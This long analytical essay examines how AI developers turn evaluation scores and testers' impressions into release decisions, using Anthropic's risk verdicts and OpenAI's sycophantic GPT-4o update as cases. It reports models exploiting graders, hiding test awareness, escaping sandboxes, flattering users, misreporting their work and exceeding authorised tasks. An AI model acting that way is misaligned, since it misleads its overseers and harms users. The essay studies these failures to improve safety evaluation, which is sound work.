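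Reading a model's written reasoning can reveal some of this, but perhaps not most of it. In about 0.1% of training episodes, Opus 4.8 openly speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. When Anthropic examined the model's internal activity in a sample of episodes, it found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5%, and signs that it was exploiting this awareness in about 0.5%. These categories are not directly comparable, and Anthropic considers some of the 0.5% harmless. Still, the figures suggest that someone reading only the written reasoning would have missed many of the cases.

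Anthropic responds that the effects on behaviour appeared modest and that it does not rely on any one method. It has also been open about the problem, and most of the evidence against its tests comes from its own research. Because Opus 4.8 can recognise tests, a reassuring score is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for a model that could not, though this does not show that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

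Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2, released in November, and its sister version Fable 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that they were being evaluated than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says that this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict, and that the company also draws on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, external testing and research into the models' inner workings.

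One of Mythos 5.2's best results is hard to interpret. Anthropic put its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model from reaching anything outside. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Training may have made the model more restrained, or the model may have recognised a trap more often. Claude Opus 5.5 gives the first explanation some support, since it escaped in only 3.3% of scenarios although it voiced suspicion less often. But a model may suspect a test without saying so.

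### How Anthropic turns the scores into a verdict

Someone then has to turn dozens of scores into a statement about risk. Anthropic describes how it does this for catastrophic risks from Opus 4.8, a narrower question than whether the model has a good character. Staff gather evidence from automated evaluations, outside experts and other sources, and specialists write up findings for colleagues to comment on. The material goes to the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes the "ultimate determination" of how the model affects the company's existing risk analysis. Anthropic mentions no formula for this last step.

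Its recent verdicts on the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning harm from a model that pursues aims its developer did not intend, fit this description:

| Model | Date (2026) | Verdict | Reason Anthropic gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | Very low | No new concerning tendencies, and no more capable overall than a model already judged very low |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | Low | More uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations |
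| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Low | The overall assessment in its August risk report still holds |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains the change from "very low" to "low", and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 keeps the new verdict. The change resembles a broken-leg case because the incidents were definite facts missing from the audit scores. But everyone knows that a person in a hip cast is unlikely to go to the cinema, while nobody can say how much these incidents should raise the estimated risk. Outsiders can't tell whether a second officer with the same evidence would have chosen "low", "very low" or something worse.

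A model can score well on conduct and still be judged riskier. *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic called the model its best-aligned by a significant margin but also said it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released. Both can be true because a more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves. Judging the overall risk means weighing rarer misconduct against greater capability, which can't be done from conduct scores alone.

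The blogger thezvi describes the process in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*: "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe." He thinks this usually leads to good decisions, and he tentatively agrees that the risk of misalignment from Mythos 5.2 is low. But he complains that Anthropic doesn't say what higher number would have changed its verdict on biological risk. This is a serious objection, because a developer that sets no threshold in advance can dismiss any rise in the scores as not quite enough.

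Besides comparing impressions in a meeting, Anthropic sets out its verdict as a written argument. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims, many of them graded in words. For example, the report claims that Anthropic's models are "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has detected. It supports this with four claims about Anthropic's experience with earlier models, its experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, the training of the current models, and its alignment assessment. In each of the four, the report concludes only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

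Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one, but only if they are independent. Suppose that experience with earlier models puts the chance of undetected misalignment at 20%, and that each of the other three lines of evidence halves the odds. The chance then falls to about 3%. But if those three lines all depend on the same tests, and a model that recognised the tests could pass them all, they should count as one, and the chance is about 11%. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, but leaves readers to judge how much to discount the argument.

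In Sawyer's terms, Anthropic collects most of this evidence by fixed procedures and combines it by judgment. Its cards for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 also include informal reports from staff who tried the models, so the verdict is a clinical composite, the same category as the predictions of Sarbin's counselors. The research on combining evidence applies to the verdict even though a machine produced most of the scores, because a committee can weigh thirty audit scores as inconsistently as a counselor weighs test results.

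The research does not show that a formula would do better here, because the studies in which rules outperformed experts checked both against outcomes, and no such record exists for catastrophic harm from AI models. A simple average of audit scores would also let high scores for politeness offset evidence of sabotage. Anthropic's written argument is closer to structured professional judgment, which predicted reoffending about as well as formulas did. But forensic psychologists who use that method work from factors that earlier research had linked to reoffending, and Anthropic has no comparable evidence for most of the claims on its list.

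## Testers' doubts and good metrics in OpenAI's April 2025 GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update scored well and users in a trial liked it, but some experienced testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI released it and began withdrawing it three days later. The company published a detailed account of the decision on 2 May.

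### How OpenAI trained and released the update

For each update to GPT-4o, engineers try many small changes to the training separately, then combine the promising ones into a single model. The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to prompts, several reward signals score each answer, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. Their relative weights shape how the finished model behaves.

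The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this change and others involving memory and fresher data had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour the more agreeable answer. Lambert adds that a model trained on several rewards will optimise for whichever is easiest to increase, and that OpenAI had added complexity to its training faster than it had extended its tests.

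In the *New York Times* article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) draw on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees to describe how the company chose the version it released. Staff narrowed many candidates to the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety, then tried those on some users in A/B tests. A version called HH did best. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it every day. Then Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried HH and said it felt off.

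OpenAI says it had to decide whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It decided to launch because trial users had reacted well. The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was praising them too much. When one asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, the chatbot replied that it had potential. OpenAI later acknowledged that, worse than flattering users, the model had also fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

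By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, to reduce the damage. On Monday 28 April it began fully rolling the model back to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

### What each signal could show

None of the evaluation sets that OpenAI used to approve launches tracked sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the release process. A model that flatters its users can solve equations as well as one that doesn't, so the good scores were almost no evidence about flattery. Lambert estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before the release, but on this question hundreds of good results deserved no more weight than one good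 result in mathematics.

The A/B tests were misleading about flattery, because a flattering model should do well in them. As an invented example, suppose that one update in ten is badly sycophantic, and that a sycophantic update wins its A/B test 80% of the time, compared with 50% for a sound one. A win then raises the chance that the update is sycophantic from 10% to about 15%. The chance goes up whenever flattery helps a model win. The tests were still useful for detecting other faults, such as curt or unhelpful answers.

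The trial was also not fully independent of the training, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and then judged it partly by them. If training had taught the model to earn approval by flattering people, the trial would have counted that as an improvement. Choosing the most popular of several candidates would tend to select the one that flattered most successfully. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement published before the full account, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A trial in which a user rates one answer at a time has the same weakness.

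Only the testers reported anything that pointed to the fault, but accounts differ on how clearly they did so. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time, and that some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a more specific complaint from a member of the Model Behavior team, who told them that HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users with over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team created a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

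The accounts may be compatible. The article mentions the channel before the launch decision but does not date it, and a team can discuss a worry among themselves without putting it in a formal report. OpenAI also looks better if the warning was vague, and employees recalling it months later may remember it as clearer than it was. If the testers named sycophancy, colleagues could have checked quickly by giving the old and new models the same bad business ideas, but a warning only that the tone had changed would have given managers much less to act on.

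Even a vague doubt could have justified a delay. In the example above, a successful trial leaves a 15% chance that the update is sycophantic. If testers feel uneasy about 60% of sycophantic updates and 20% of sound ones, their unease raises that chance to about 35%. The update would still probably be sound, but OpenAI should hold it if releasing a sycophantic model is more than about twice as bad as delaying a sound one. That is plausible, since 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

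The harm from this update is harder to measure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three who died. But those cases span several versions of the chatbot and a much longer period than the few days HH was available. They show how serious the consequences of a validating chatbot may be, but can't be used to estimate how much harm OpenAI would have prevented by holding back HH.

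### What kind of warning it was

Meehl's broken-leg case justifies an override because the fact is rare, obvious to everyone and nearly decisive. The testers' warning does not fit this case, because a tester's sense that a model is slightly off is none of these things. The designers of OpenAI's tests could also have foreseen sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that a researcher had identified the risk in 2021, that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022, and that OpenAI had recently listed it as something ChatGPT should avoid.

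The tests did not measure sycophancy, much as the bail algorithm did not include drug problems. In both cases, the remedy is to measure the missing variable every time. OpenAI was already working on sycophancy tests when it released HH, and it sped up that work afterwards.

A test for sycophancy might not have stopped the launch. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, a former leader of OpenAI's dangerous-capability testing says that the company should definitely have had such tests, but asks what they would have shown. Suppose the old model endorsed a bad idea in 30% of test conversations and the new one in 36%. Managers who had not decided beforehand how large an increase was too large could still have launched the new model because users liked it.

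To the managers who had to decide in April, however, the warning was a hunch. They could not tell whether the testers were recognising a known fault they could not name or just disliked an unfamiliar style. It is plausible that they were recognising a fault, because flattery shows partly in tone, which testers can judge from a conversation. The nurses who sensed infections in newborns could not at first say what they had noticed either. But the testers' being right does not establish that their hunch was skilled intuition, since an unskilled guess is also sometimes right.

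OpenAI's decision to release the update was a holistic judgment, even though it favoured the numbers, so the episode is not good evidence against mechanical rules. OpenAI had cut-offs for its safety evaluations, and the update evidently passed them. For personality, OpenAI had no rule for combining scores, user reactions and testers' comments into a verdict. People considered all of this evidence and decided that the users' reaction mattered most.

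### A case chosen by its outcome

OpenAI concluded that it should value hands-on testing more and be critical of metrics that conflict with it. The second conclusion is well supported, even without the testers' objections. OpenAI could tell from its own records that it had no test for sycophancy at launch, and it knows that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

A single success is very little evidence of how often testers are right. The public knows about the testers' doubts because the update failed badly enough for OpenAI to write an explanation. If users had been happy, nobody outside the company would have heard that a few testers thought the model felt slightly off, and the testers themselves might have forgotten it. Measuring their accuracy would require counting how often updates turned out well or badly, both when testers had warned about them and when they hadn't.

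| | The update turned out badly | The update turned out well |
|---|---|---|
| **Testers had doubts** | The April 2025 update, and an unknown number of others | Unknown |
| **Testers were satisfied** | Unknown | Unknown |

Two hypothetical companies each release 20 updates, of which 2 fail. Testers at the first company have doubts about only those 2, while testers at the second have doubts about 10, including the 2 that fail. Either company could truthfully report that its testers had warned about a bad launch. But the first company's testers are right every time they have doubts, while the second's are right only one time in five, and managers there who obeyed every warning would hold back eight sound updates.

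The number of testers also matters, and OpenAI says only that "some" of them felt something was off. If each of ten testers has an independent 10% chance of feeling uneasy about a sound model, at least one will feel uneasy about roughly 65% of sound models. A report that some testers have doubts is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many testers there were and how many usually object.

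Lambert draws a broader lesson from the episode by quoting Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, who said that when data and anecdotes disagree, "the anecdotes are usually right", because the company is usually measuring the wrong thing. This fits April 2025, when OpenAI had no measure of flattery to compare with the testers' impressions. But in METR's trial of software developers, which measured exactly what the developers were judging, the recorded times were right and the developers' impressions were wrong. Bezos's "usually" is therefore too strong, and managers can learn more by asking whether any of the metrics covers what the testers are complaining about.

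The outcome column is also flawed because public outcry is a poor measure of whether an update was sound. OpenAI restored a version from late March, known as GG, which it described as more balanced. Yet Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG. OpenAI kept GG anyway because it did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Users had not revolted against GG, so a tally based on complaints would have listed it as a success.

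Nobody has reported what testers thought of GG before its release. If they were satisfied, GG is another update that testers liked and that turned out badly, which makes their success in April less impressive. If they had doubts, their record improves. A milder fault may also be harder to notice, and testers who had used GG for a month may have come to see its flattery as normal and so noticed only that HH was worse.

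### OpenAI's promises and its later releases

OpenAI promised to block launches over behaviour problems, including hallucination, deception, reliability and personality. It said it would do this based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, and planned to let volunteers try some models and comment before launch. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it promised to announce even small updates in future, along with their known limitations.

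The promise to act on qualitative signals doesn't specify how strong a signal must be, how many testers must share it or who decides. If one uneasy tester were enough to stop a release, the ten testers in the example above would block most sound releases. OpenAI can hardly have meant that, so the promise mainly allows managers to act on testers' doubts and commits them to very little in any particular case.

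GPT-5, which OpenAI made the default in August 2025, validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the nonprofit Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. Some users complained that it was colder and that they had lost a friend. By October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT was telling staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and a memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI had released a model that some users liked less, but it was still under pressure to give weight to the kind of evidence that had misled it in April.

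The clearest example of OpenAI stopping a launch over a model's character is GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour in internal tests than its predecessor, sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what it had done. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, Jain said the model was less likely than before to give up on hard tasks, but that this gain was not enough.

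This is a real change from April 2025, when OpenAI used its deception tests mostly to track progress. But OpenAI reportedly held GPT-6.1 because of test results, and the traits at issue already had names and tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on the previous model, has sections on obeying restrictions and on deceiving users. However, NDTV Profit reports that researchers flagged problematic behaviour during testing, so someone may have noticed the fault by hand before test scores confirmed it. OpenAI's reasons may also have had little to do with its 2025 promise. In the weeks before the decision, the company came under much closer scrutiny after disclosing that its AI agents had accessed outside systems without permission.

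OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after it held back GPT-6.1, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's system card, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 partly for a similar fault. GPT-6.2 may still be much more candid than GPT-6.1 was, but unless OpenAI states its standard for release, outsiders can't tell whether the new model met it or whether managers judged the trade-off differently the second time.

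None of these decisions tests the harder part of the promise, which applies when the metrics look good and only the testers object. OpenAI would have little reason to announce that it had held back a model on testers' objections alone, and users would not know an update was missing. A release that went ahead despite testers' doubts and turned out well would also attract little attention. The public is most likely to learn about testers' doubts after another failure, which again would not show how often such doubts are wrong.

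## Rules for combining testers' impressions with metrics

OpenAI has promised to take its testers' doubts more seriously, but a manager with good scores and three uneasy testers still has to decide whether to launch. The manager can follow the metrics, follow the testers, or use the testers' impressions to supplement the metrics. There is a serious argument for each policy, but each argument depends on a premise that may not hold for a given release.

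### The case for yielding

The argument for yielding runs as follows:

1. With the same evidence, a fixed rule predicts at least as well as experts in most comparisons.
2. So when an expert and a rule disagree about a case, the rule is at least as likely to be right.
3. A release decision is such a case, with the testers as the experts and the metrics as the rule.
4. So when testers object to a model with good metrics, the company should release it.

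The first two steps are sound on average, but the third is usually false. The weights in Sarbin's equation came from earlier students' grades, but nobody has derived weights for release metrics from what happened after launch. A tester who finds a model servile also doesn't contradict its mathematics score, because the score isn't a prediction about servility.

The case for trusting a metric over a tester's impression is much stronger when the metric measures what the tester is complaining about. Suppose a company has compared its old and new models in thousands of conversations that call for an unwelcome answer, and found that the new one flatters users no more than the old. If one tester feels after an afternoon that the new model flatters more, that impression should count for little.

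Testers may reply that they are better than the average expert. Grove and Meehl answer clinicians who say this by imagining 20 studies with five clinicians each, in which only one or two of the 100 clinicians beat the formula. A clinician who has not kept score has no evidence of being one of them. A senior tester who says "I'm usually right about these things" is in much the same position. But the metrics of a model's character have no record of predicting trouble either, so Grove and Meehl's argument gives the company no reason to prefer the metrics.

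### The case for overriding

The premises for letting testers override the metrics are easier to accept. Some faults show up in conversation before anyone has written a test for them, experienced testers sometimes notice them, and a bad launch can do far more harm than a delay. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o is one example that supports the first two. But it follows from these premises only that the company should take an objection seriously. To conclude that an objection should stop a release, the company would also need to know how often its testers object to good models, and no developer seems to have published that figure.

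Some objections need no such record. If a tester has a transcript in which the model hid a failed task from its user, and colleagues who repeat the task get the same result, the company can hold the model's release because of the transcript, without asking how good the tester's judgment is. This is close to Meehl's broken leg, because everyone can see the fact and agree on what it means. The decision is harder when the tester can say only that something feels off.

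### "We use both"

Most practitioners seem to prefer supplementing. In *Holistic and Mechanical Combination in Psychological Assessment*, Neumann, Niessen and colleagues (2022) ran two surveys of people involved in hiring, plus two focus groups, to find out why so few use rules. Many said they mostly combine information in their heads, usually in teams. One of their reasons for avoiding rules was the belief that mixing the two methods gives the best decisions. Many also misunderstood the methods even after reading a long explanation. The researchers recruited the first survey's participants largely through a group interested in evidence-based hiring, so other recruiters may know even less about rules.

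Grove and Meehl point out that a dental school can't both admit and reject the same applicant, and likewise a team can't both release a model and hold it back. They also quote the statistician Kendall's joke that if people disagreed over which way the earth rotates, some well-meaning citizen would suggest that the truth lay in between, and that perhaps it did not rotate at all.

Unlike the dental school in the example, a developer can wait. But a company that holds a model back on the planned launch day has followed its testers, not reached a compromise, and it still has to decide what would end the delay. A plan to "supplement" one kind of evidence with the other is therefore a policy only if the company has stated what it will do when the two conflict.

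Neumann and colleagues describe two ways, from Sawyer's classification, that a company can use expert judgment and a statistical rule in sequence. In a clinical synthesis, a person sees the rule's prediction along with the other evidence and then decides. Bail judges who receive an algorithm's recommendation work this way, and most of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm. In a mechanical synthesis, the person records an overall judgment first, and a rule adds it to the other scores with a fixed weight.

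*A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection* (Meijer, Neumann and colleagues, 2020) works through a mechanical synthesis for five invented applicants for a manager's job. Each applicant gets a score from 1 to 5 on an ability test, a conscientiousness scale, a life-history questionnaire and a structured interview. The decision maker's overall impression is a fifth score on the same scale.

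| Applicant | Sum of the four scores | Overall impression | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 3 | 18 |
| 2 | 13 | 3.5 | 16.5 |
| 3 | 11 | 3.5 | 14.5 |
| 4 | 13.5 | 2 | 15.5 |
| 5 | 17 | 2.5 | 19.5 |

The impression changes the order of applicants 2 and 4, who were half a point apart. It doesn't displace applicant 5, who made a poor impression but led by two points on the sum of the other four scores. Meijer and colleagues say that adding an impression this way usually doesn't improve decisions, but does no harm unless its weight is high. They say it also gives decision makers a greater sense of control.

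A sum is a poor rule for releasing an AI model, though, because a high score for clarity could make up for a failed test of deception. Another procedure in the tutorial fits better. An employer with many applicants can screen them by rule and then choose holistically among those who pass, since most of them will be good. A developer with several candidate versions could likewise drop any that fail an evaluation and let its testers choose among the rest. This works only if the screening covers the faults that matter. OpenAI narrowed its candidates by their scores in April 2025, but none of those scores measured flattery.

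### What an objection is worth

The right response to an objection depends on how often testers are right and on what each mistake costs. No developer has published such figures, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose 5% of releases with good metrics have a serious hidden fault, and that the testers as a group object to 60% of the faulty releases and 15% of the sound ones. In 400 releases, this would give:

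| | Testers object | Testers don't object | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden fault | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Sound | 57 | 323 | 380 |
| Total | 69 | 331 | 400 |

After an objection, the chance of a fault is 12 in 69, or about 17%. If the testers don't object, it is 8 in 331, or about 2.4%. An objection more than triples the risk from the overall rate of 5%, but about five in six objections are false alarms.

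Suppose the company can hold a release for a check that will find the fault if there is one. The hold costs H whatever the check finds, and launching a faulty model costs L. If the chance of a fault is p, launching without the check costs p × L on average, so the hold pays when

L / H > 1 / p

If testers object, holding the release is worthwhile when a bad launch does more than about 6 times as much harm as a hold. If they don't object, a bad launch must do more than about 41 times as much harm. The next table shows the total harm from three policies over the 400 releases, counting each hold as 1.

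| Cost of a bad launch | Never hold | Hold after an objection | Hold every release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 holds | 60 | 93 | 400 |
| 10 holds | 200 | 149 | 400 |
| 50 holds | 1,000 | 469 | 400 |

The testers' view should change the decision only when a bad launch does between 6 and 41 times as much harm as a hold. Below that range, the company should launch despite the objection. Above it, the company should check every release, even one that all the testers like. Managers who argue about whether to trust their testers may therefore actually be disagreeing about how much harm a bad launch does. Making the check less burdensome also moves the company towards checking everything.

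These averages over 400 releases still matter to a manager who has to decide about only one. Grove and Meehl give the example of a prisoner who is forced to play Russian roulette once and may choose between a revolver with one of its six chambers loaded and a revolver with five loaded. He would be foolish to ignore the odds because he is playing only once.

The threshold of 6 is sensitive to the assumptions, as a few changes to the example show.

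| Change to the example | Chance of a fault after an objection | A hold pays if a bad launch costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 17% | 6 holds |
| The check finds only half of the faults | 17% | 12 holds |
| Testers object to 40% of sound releases | 7% | 14 holds |
| A good test has already made the fault rarer, at 1% of releases | 4% | 26 holds |

The last row quantifies the argument for yielding. When a good test already covers a tester's complaint, the fault is less likely to be there, so the tester deserves less attention even though their skill hasn't changed.

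These figures don't justify scrapping a model because testers object to it. After an objection, the model in the example still has an 83% chance of being sound, and scrapping it would waste months of work. Checking whether it is sound would take only a few days.

### A one-way rule

One way to state the "supplement" policy is that an objection from testers can start an investigation or delay a launch, but a good impression can't excuse a failed metric.

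| | Testers object | Testers don't object |
|---|---|---|
| **All metrics pass** | Hold for a check of fixed length, then release if it finds nothing | Release |
| **A metric fails** | Don't release | Don't release |

The rules are asymmetric because testers can easily miss a fault. A few hundred conversations will seldom reveal rare or hidden behaviour, so a tester's approval is weak evidence that a model is sound. If a failed deception test puts the chance of a real fault at 50%, approval from testers as good as those in the example lowers it only to about 32%. Staff who have worked on a model for months also have reasons to like it that are unrelated to its honesty.

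A serious weakness of the rule is that sound models can fail metrics by chance. If a company has 30 tests, and each wrongly fails a sound model 2% of the time, about 45% of sound models will fail at least one. A company that strictly followed the rule would block all of these models, and its managers would soon look for excuses to ignore it. The remedy is to let staff challenge a failed metric with evidence, though liking the model would not count. They could rerun the test on new cases, or read the transcripts and find that the model judge misunderstood them.

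False alarms from testers are a smaller problem than they seem. In the example, the testers object to about one release in six, so a company with five releases a year would hold one about every 14 months. But more than four out of five holds would be false alarms, and after three or four in a row managers may stop taking objections seriously. This is less likely if they have agreed beforehand that most holds will be false alarms.

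Delaying a release can also hurt users, because it leaves them with the old model, which may have its own faults. If OpenAI had held back its April update, people would have kept using the March version, which its chief executive later said was one of the versions that flattered users too much. The decision to delay a release should take into account the problems the new model would fix.

The rule may also change how testers behave. Once an objection can delay a launch, colleagues may blame a tester for a missed deadline, and some testers will keep quiet. If testers then object half as often to both faulty and sound models, 14 of the 20 faulty releases will reach users without an objection, compared with 8 before. A model that drew an objection would still have a 17% chance of being faulty, so a manager who looked only at objections wouldn't notice the change.

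Other testers may object because they dislike a project or want more time for their own work. If such objections raised the objection rate for sound models from 15% to 40%, an objection would mean only a 7% chance of a fault. The company can reduce both problems by having an objection trigger only a short check of a stated behaviour. An opponent of the project then gains little from objecting, and an honest tester has less to fear. Managers can also ask every tester for a rating, so that nobody has to volunteer a complaint.

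### Rating traits before the whole

How testers record their impressions affects how useful those impressions are to any rule. Kahneman faced a similar problem in the Israeli army in 1956, when he found that interviewers' overall ratings of recruits predicted their success poorly. *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, which he wrote with Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony for MIT Sloan Management Review, describes how he then had interviewers score six traits separately: sense of duty, sociability, energy, punctuality, independence of thought and what the army then called "masculine pride".

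A simple average of the six scores predicted performance better than the old overall impression had. Kahneman kept an intuitive judgment but moved it to the end. He told UBS, the Swiss bank, that after scoring the traits, the interviewers closed their eyes and wrote down an overall evaluation. That impression was useful too, and combining it with the average gave the best predictions.

This is the most encouraging result for testers in the literature, because the impression improved on the formula. The article gives no correlations or sample sizes, so readers can't tell how large the gain was. The result also comes from a single army, which could see how its recruits turned out. But the procedure is easy to copy. Testers could use the same situations each time to score a model for flattery, honesty about its own mistakes, staying within instructions and needless refusals, and give their overall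 view only afterwards.

Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony extend the method to business decisions under the name Mediating Assessments Protocol. It has three parts:

- The decision makers list the few key assessments in advance. For the purchase of a company, these might include the quality of its managers.
- Different people make each assessment from the facts, without being influenced by one another or by the other assessments.
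- Nobody discusses the decision as a whole until all the ratings are on the table, unless somebody finds a fact that would end the deal, such as accounting fraud.

For each topic, the team answers the same question: how strongly does the evidence support or count against the deal, leaving aside the topic's importance? A release team could judge each of a model's traits the same way, which would make an impressive demonstration less likely to raise the model's marks for honesty.

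A venture capital firm that adopted the protocol also stopped describing founders with words like "strong", which some listeners could hear as praise and others as doubt. Its partners now compare each founder with those they have already met, and ask whether this one belongs with the best few or in the second quartile. "Slightly off" is at least as vague as "strong", so testers could instead say which earlier models flatter about as much as the new one. The comparison should go back several versions, because a model that flatters no more than last month's may still flatter too much.

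The evidence for the full protocol is thin. Members of the venture capital firm said that it saved time and led to better decisions on several investments, but people who adopt a new method usually think well of it. According to the article, measuring the protocol's effects will take years. Warning managers about their biases is probably not a good substitute. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony write in *Before You Make That Big Decision…* that, in their experience, awareness of biases has done little to improve business decisions.

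### Scores that testers haven't seen

Testers should record their ratings before they see the metrics or talk to one another. Meijer and colleagues note that a score calculated beforehand anchors the judgment that follows. This can help in hiring, because it keeps the judge close to a valid formula. But if testers of an AI model know that it has excellent scores and raise their ratings a little, the company will count the scores twice and lose the independent evidence it wanted.

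Hiding the scores has a drawback, because a tester who knows what the evaluations cover can look for faults in the gaps. The company can have testers rate the model first, then show them the results and ask them to keep looking, so that the scores don't influence the first ratings but can still guide the later search. It can also hide which of two models is the new one, because a tester who expects a new model to feel strange will probably find that it does. If the tester finds the old model just as strange, the objection may not be specific to the new one.

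### Who sets the weights

Researchers disagree about whether a rule should then combine the ratings. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony advise against explicit weights, because executives reject them and because they leave no room for intuition about how the criteria interact. They prefer to look first at any make-or-break assessment, such as whether a new technology works at all, and then judge the whole. Kuncel and colleagues favor weights. They say experts can set them even when there are too few cases to fit an equation, preferably by averaging several people's opinions. Grove and Meehl similarly suggest pooling local experts' opinions into a formal procedure, which they expect to do as well as the experts' own judgments, and probably somewhat better.

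The first group is right that people resist rules, and Neumann, Niessen and colleagues (2020), in *The Autonomy-Validity Dilemma in Mechanical Judgment Procedures*, tested how giving people more control over a rule affects their predictions. In two experiments, with 150 and 192 students, participants predicted the first-year grades of five applicants. They were more willing to use a rule if they could choose its weights or adjust its predictions than if they had to follow an optimal model strictly. But the optimal model predicted better than they did, however much freedom they had.

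That loss is certain only where an optimal model exists. Nobody has an optimal model for judging an AI model's character, so a release team that sets its own weights gives up less than the students did. The better reason to state weights is that managers who have agreed on them can't quietly change them for a model they want to launch. A reasonable compromise is to decide in advance what puts a release on hold, such as two of eight testers rating the model worse than its predecessor on the same trait, and then let people judge what the testers found.

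### From objection to test

An objection is most useful when it names something the company can measure, and Klein's premortem can help testers name it. Before a team commits to a plan, its members imagine that the plan has already failed, and each writes down why. Before a release, testers might imagine that the company had to withdraw the model three months after launch. This lets a tester raise a vague worry without seeming to oppose a project that everyone else supports. In April 2025, some OpenAI staff had already been discussing sycophancy, so in a premortem somebody would probably have written it down, and a colleague might have noticed that the company had no test for it.

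A premortem always produces reasons for failure, even for a sound model, so a long list isn't evidence of a fault. The list is better used as a source of tests than as a vote on the model. A premortem can't reveal a fault that nobody on the team can imagine, and there seems to be no study of whether it improves decisions about AI releases.

The next step is to find out what the tester noticed. Kahneman and Klein describe how neonatal nurses were questioned case by case, and the same method should suit testers. A colleague can sit down with the tester, go through the conversations that felt wrong, compare them with some that felt fine, and ask what differed. It is also easy to record what experts say when they argue for or against a decision in meetings, as Grove and Meehl suggest, since those remarks contain the facts that a formula might use.

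The company can then write prompts that should bring out the behaviour, give them to both the old and the new model, and count how often each model shows it. Smaller differences take more conversations to detect. If the old model endorses a bad idea 30% of the time and the new one 60%, about 40 conversations with each will probably reveal the difference. If the new one does so 36% of the time, the company needs about 960 with each for an 80% chance of detecting it. An automated audit could hold that many conversations in a week, but no tester could, and having a second tester try the model for an hour would not settle the question.

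If the test finds no difference, the tester who objected should read some of the test conversations and check whether they contain the behaviour that caused the worry, because a team in a hurry may measure something easier than the actual complaint. If they do, the company should normally release the model. It can then add the test to the standard set, so that a metric covers the same worry next time.

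### Keeping score of testers

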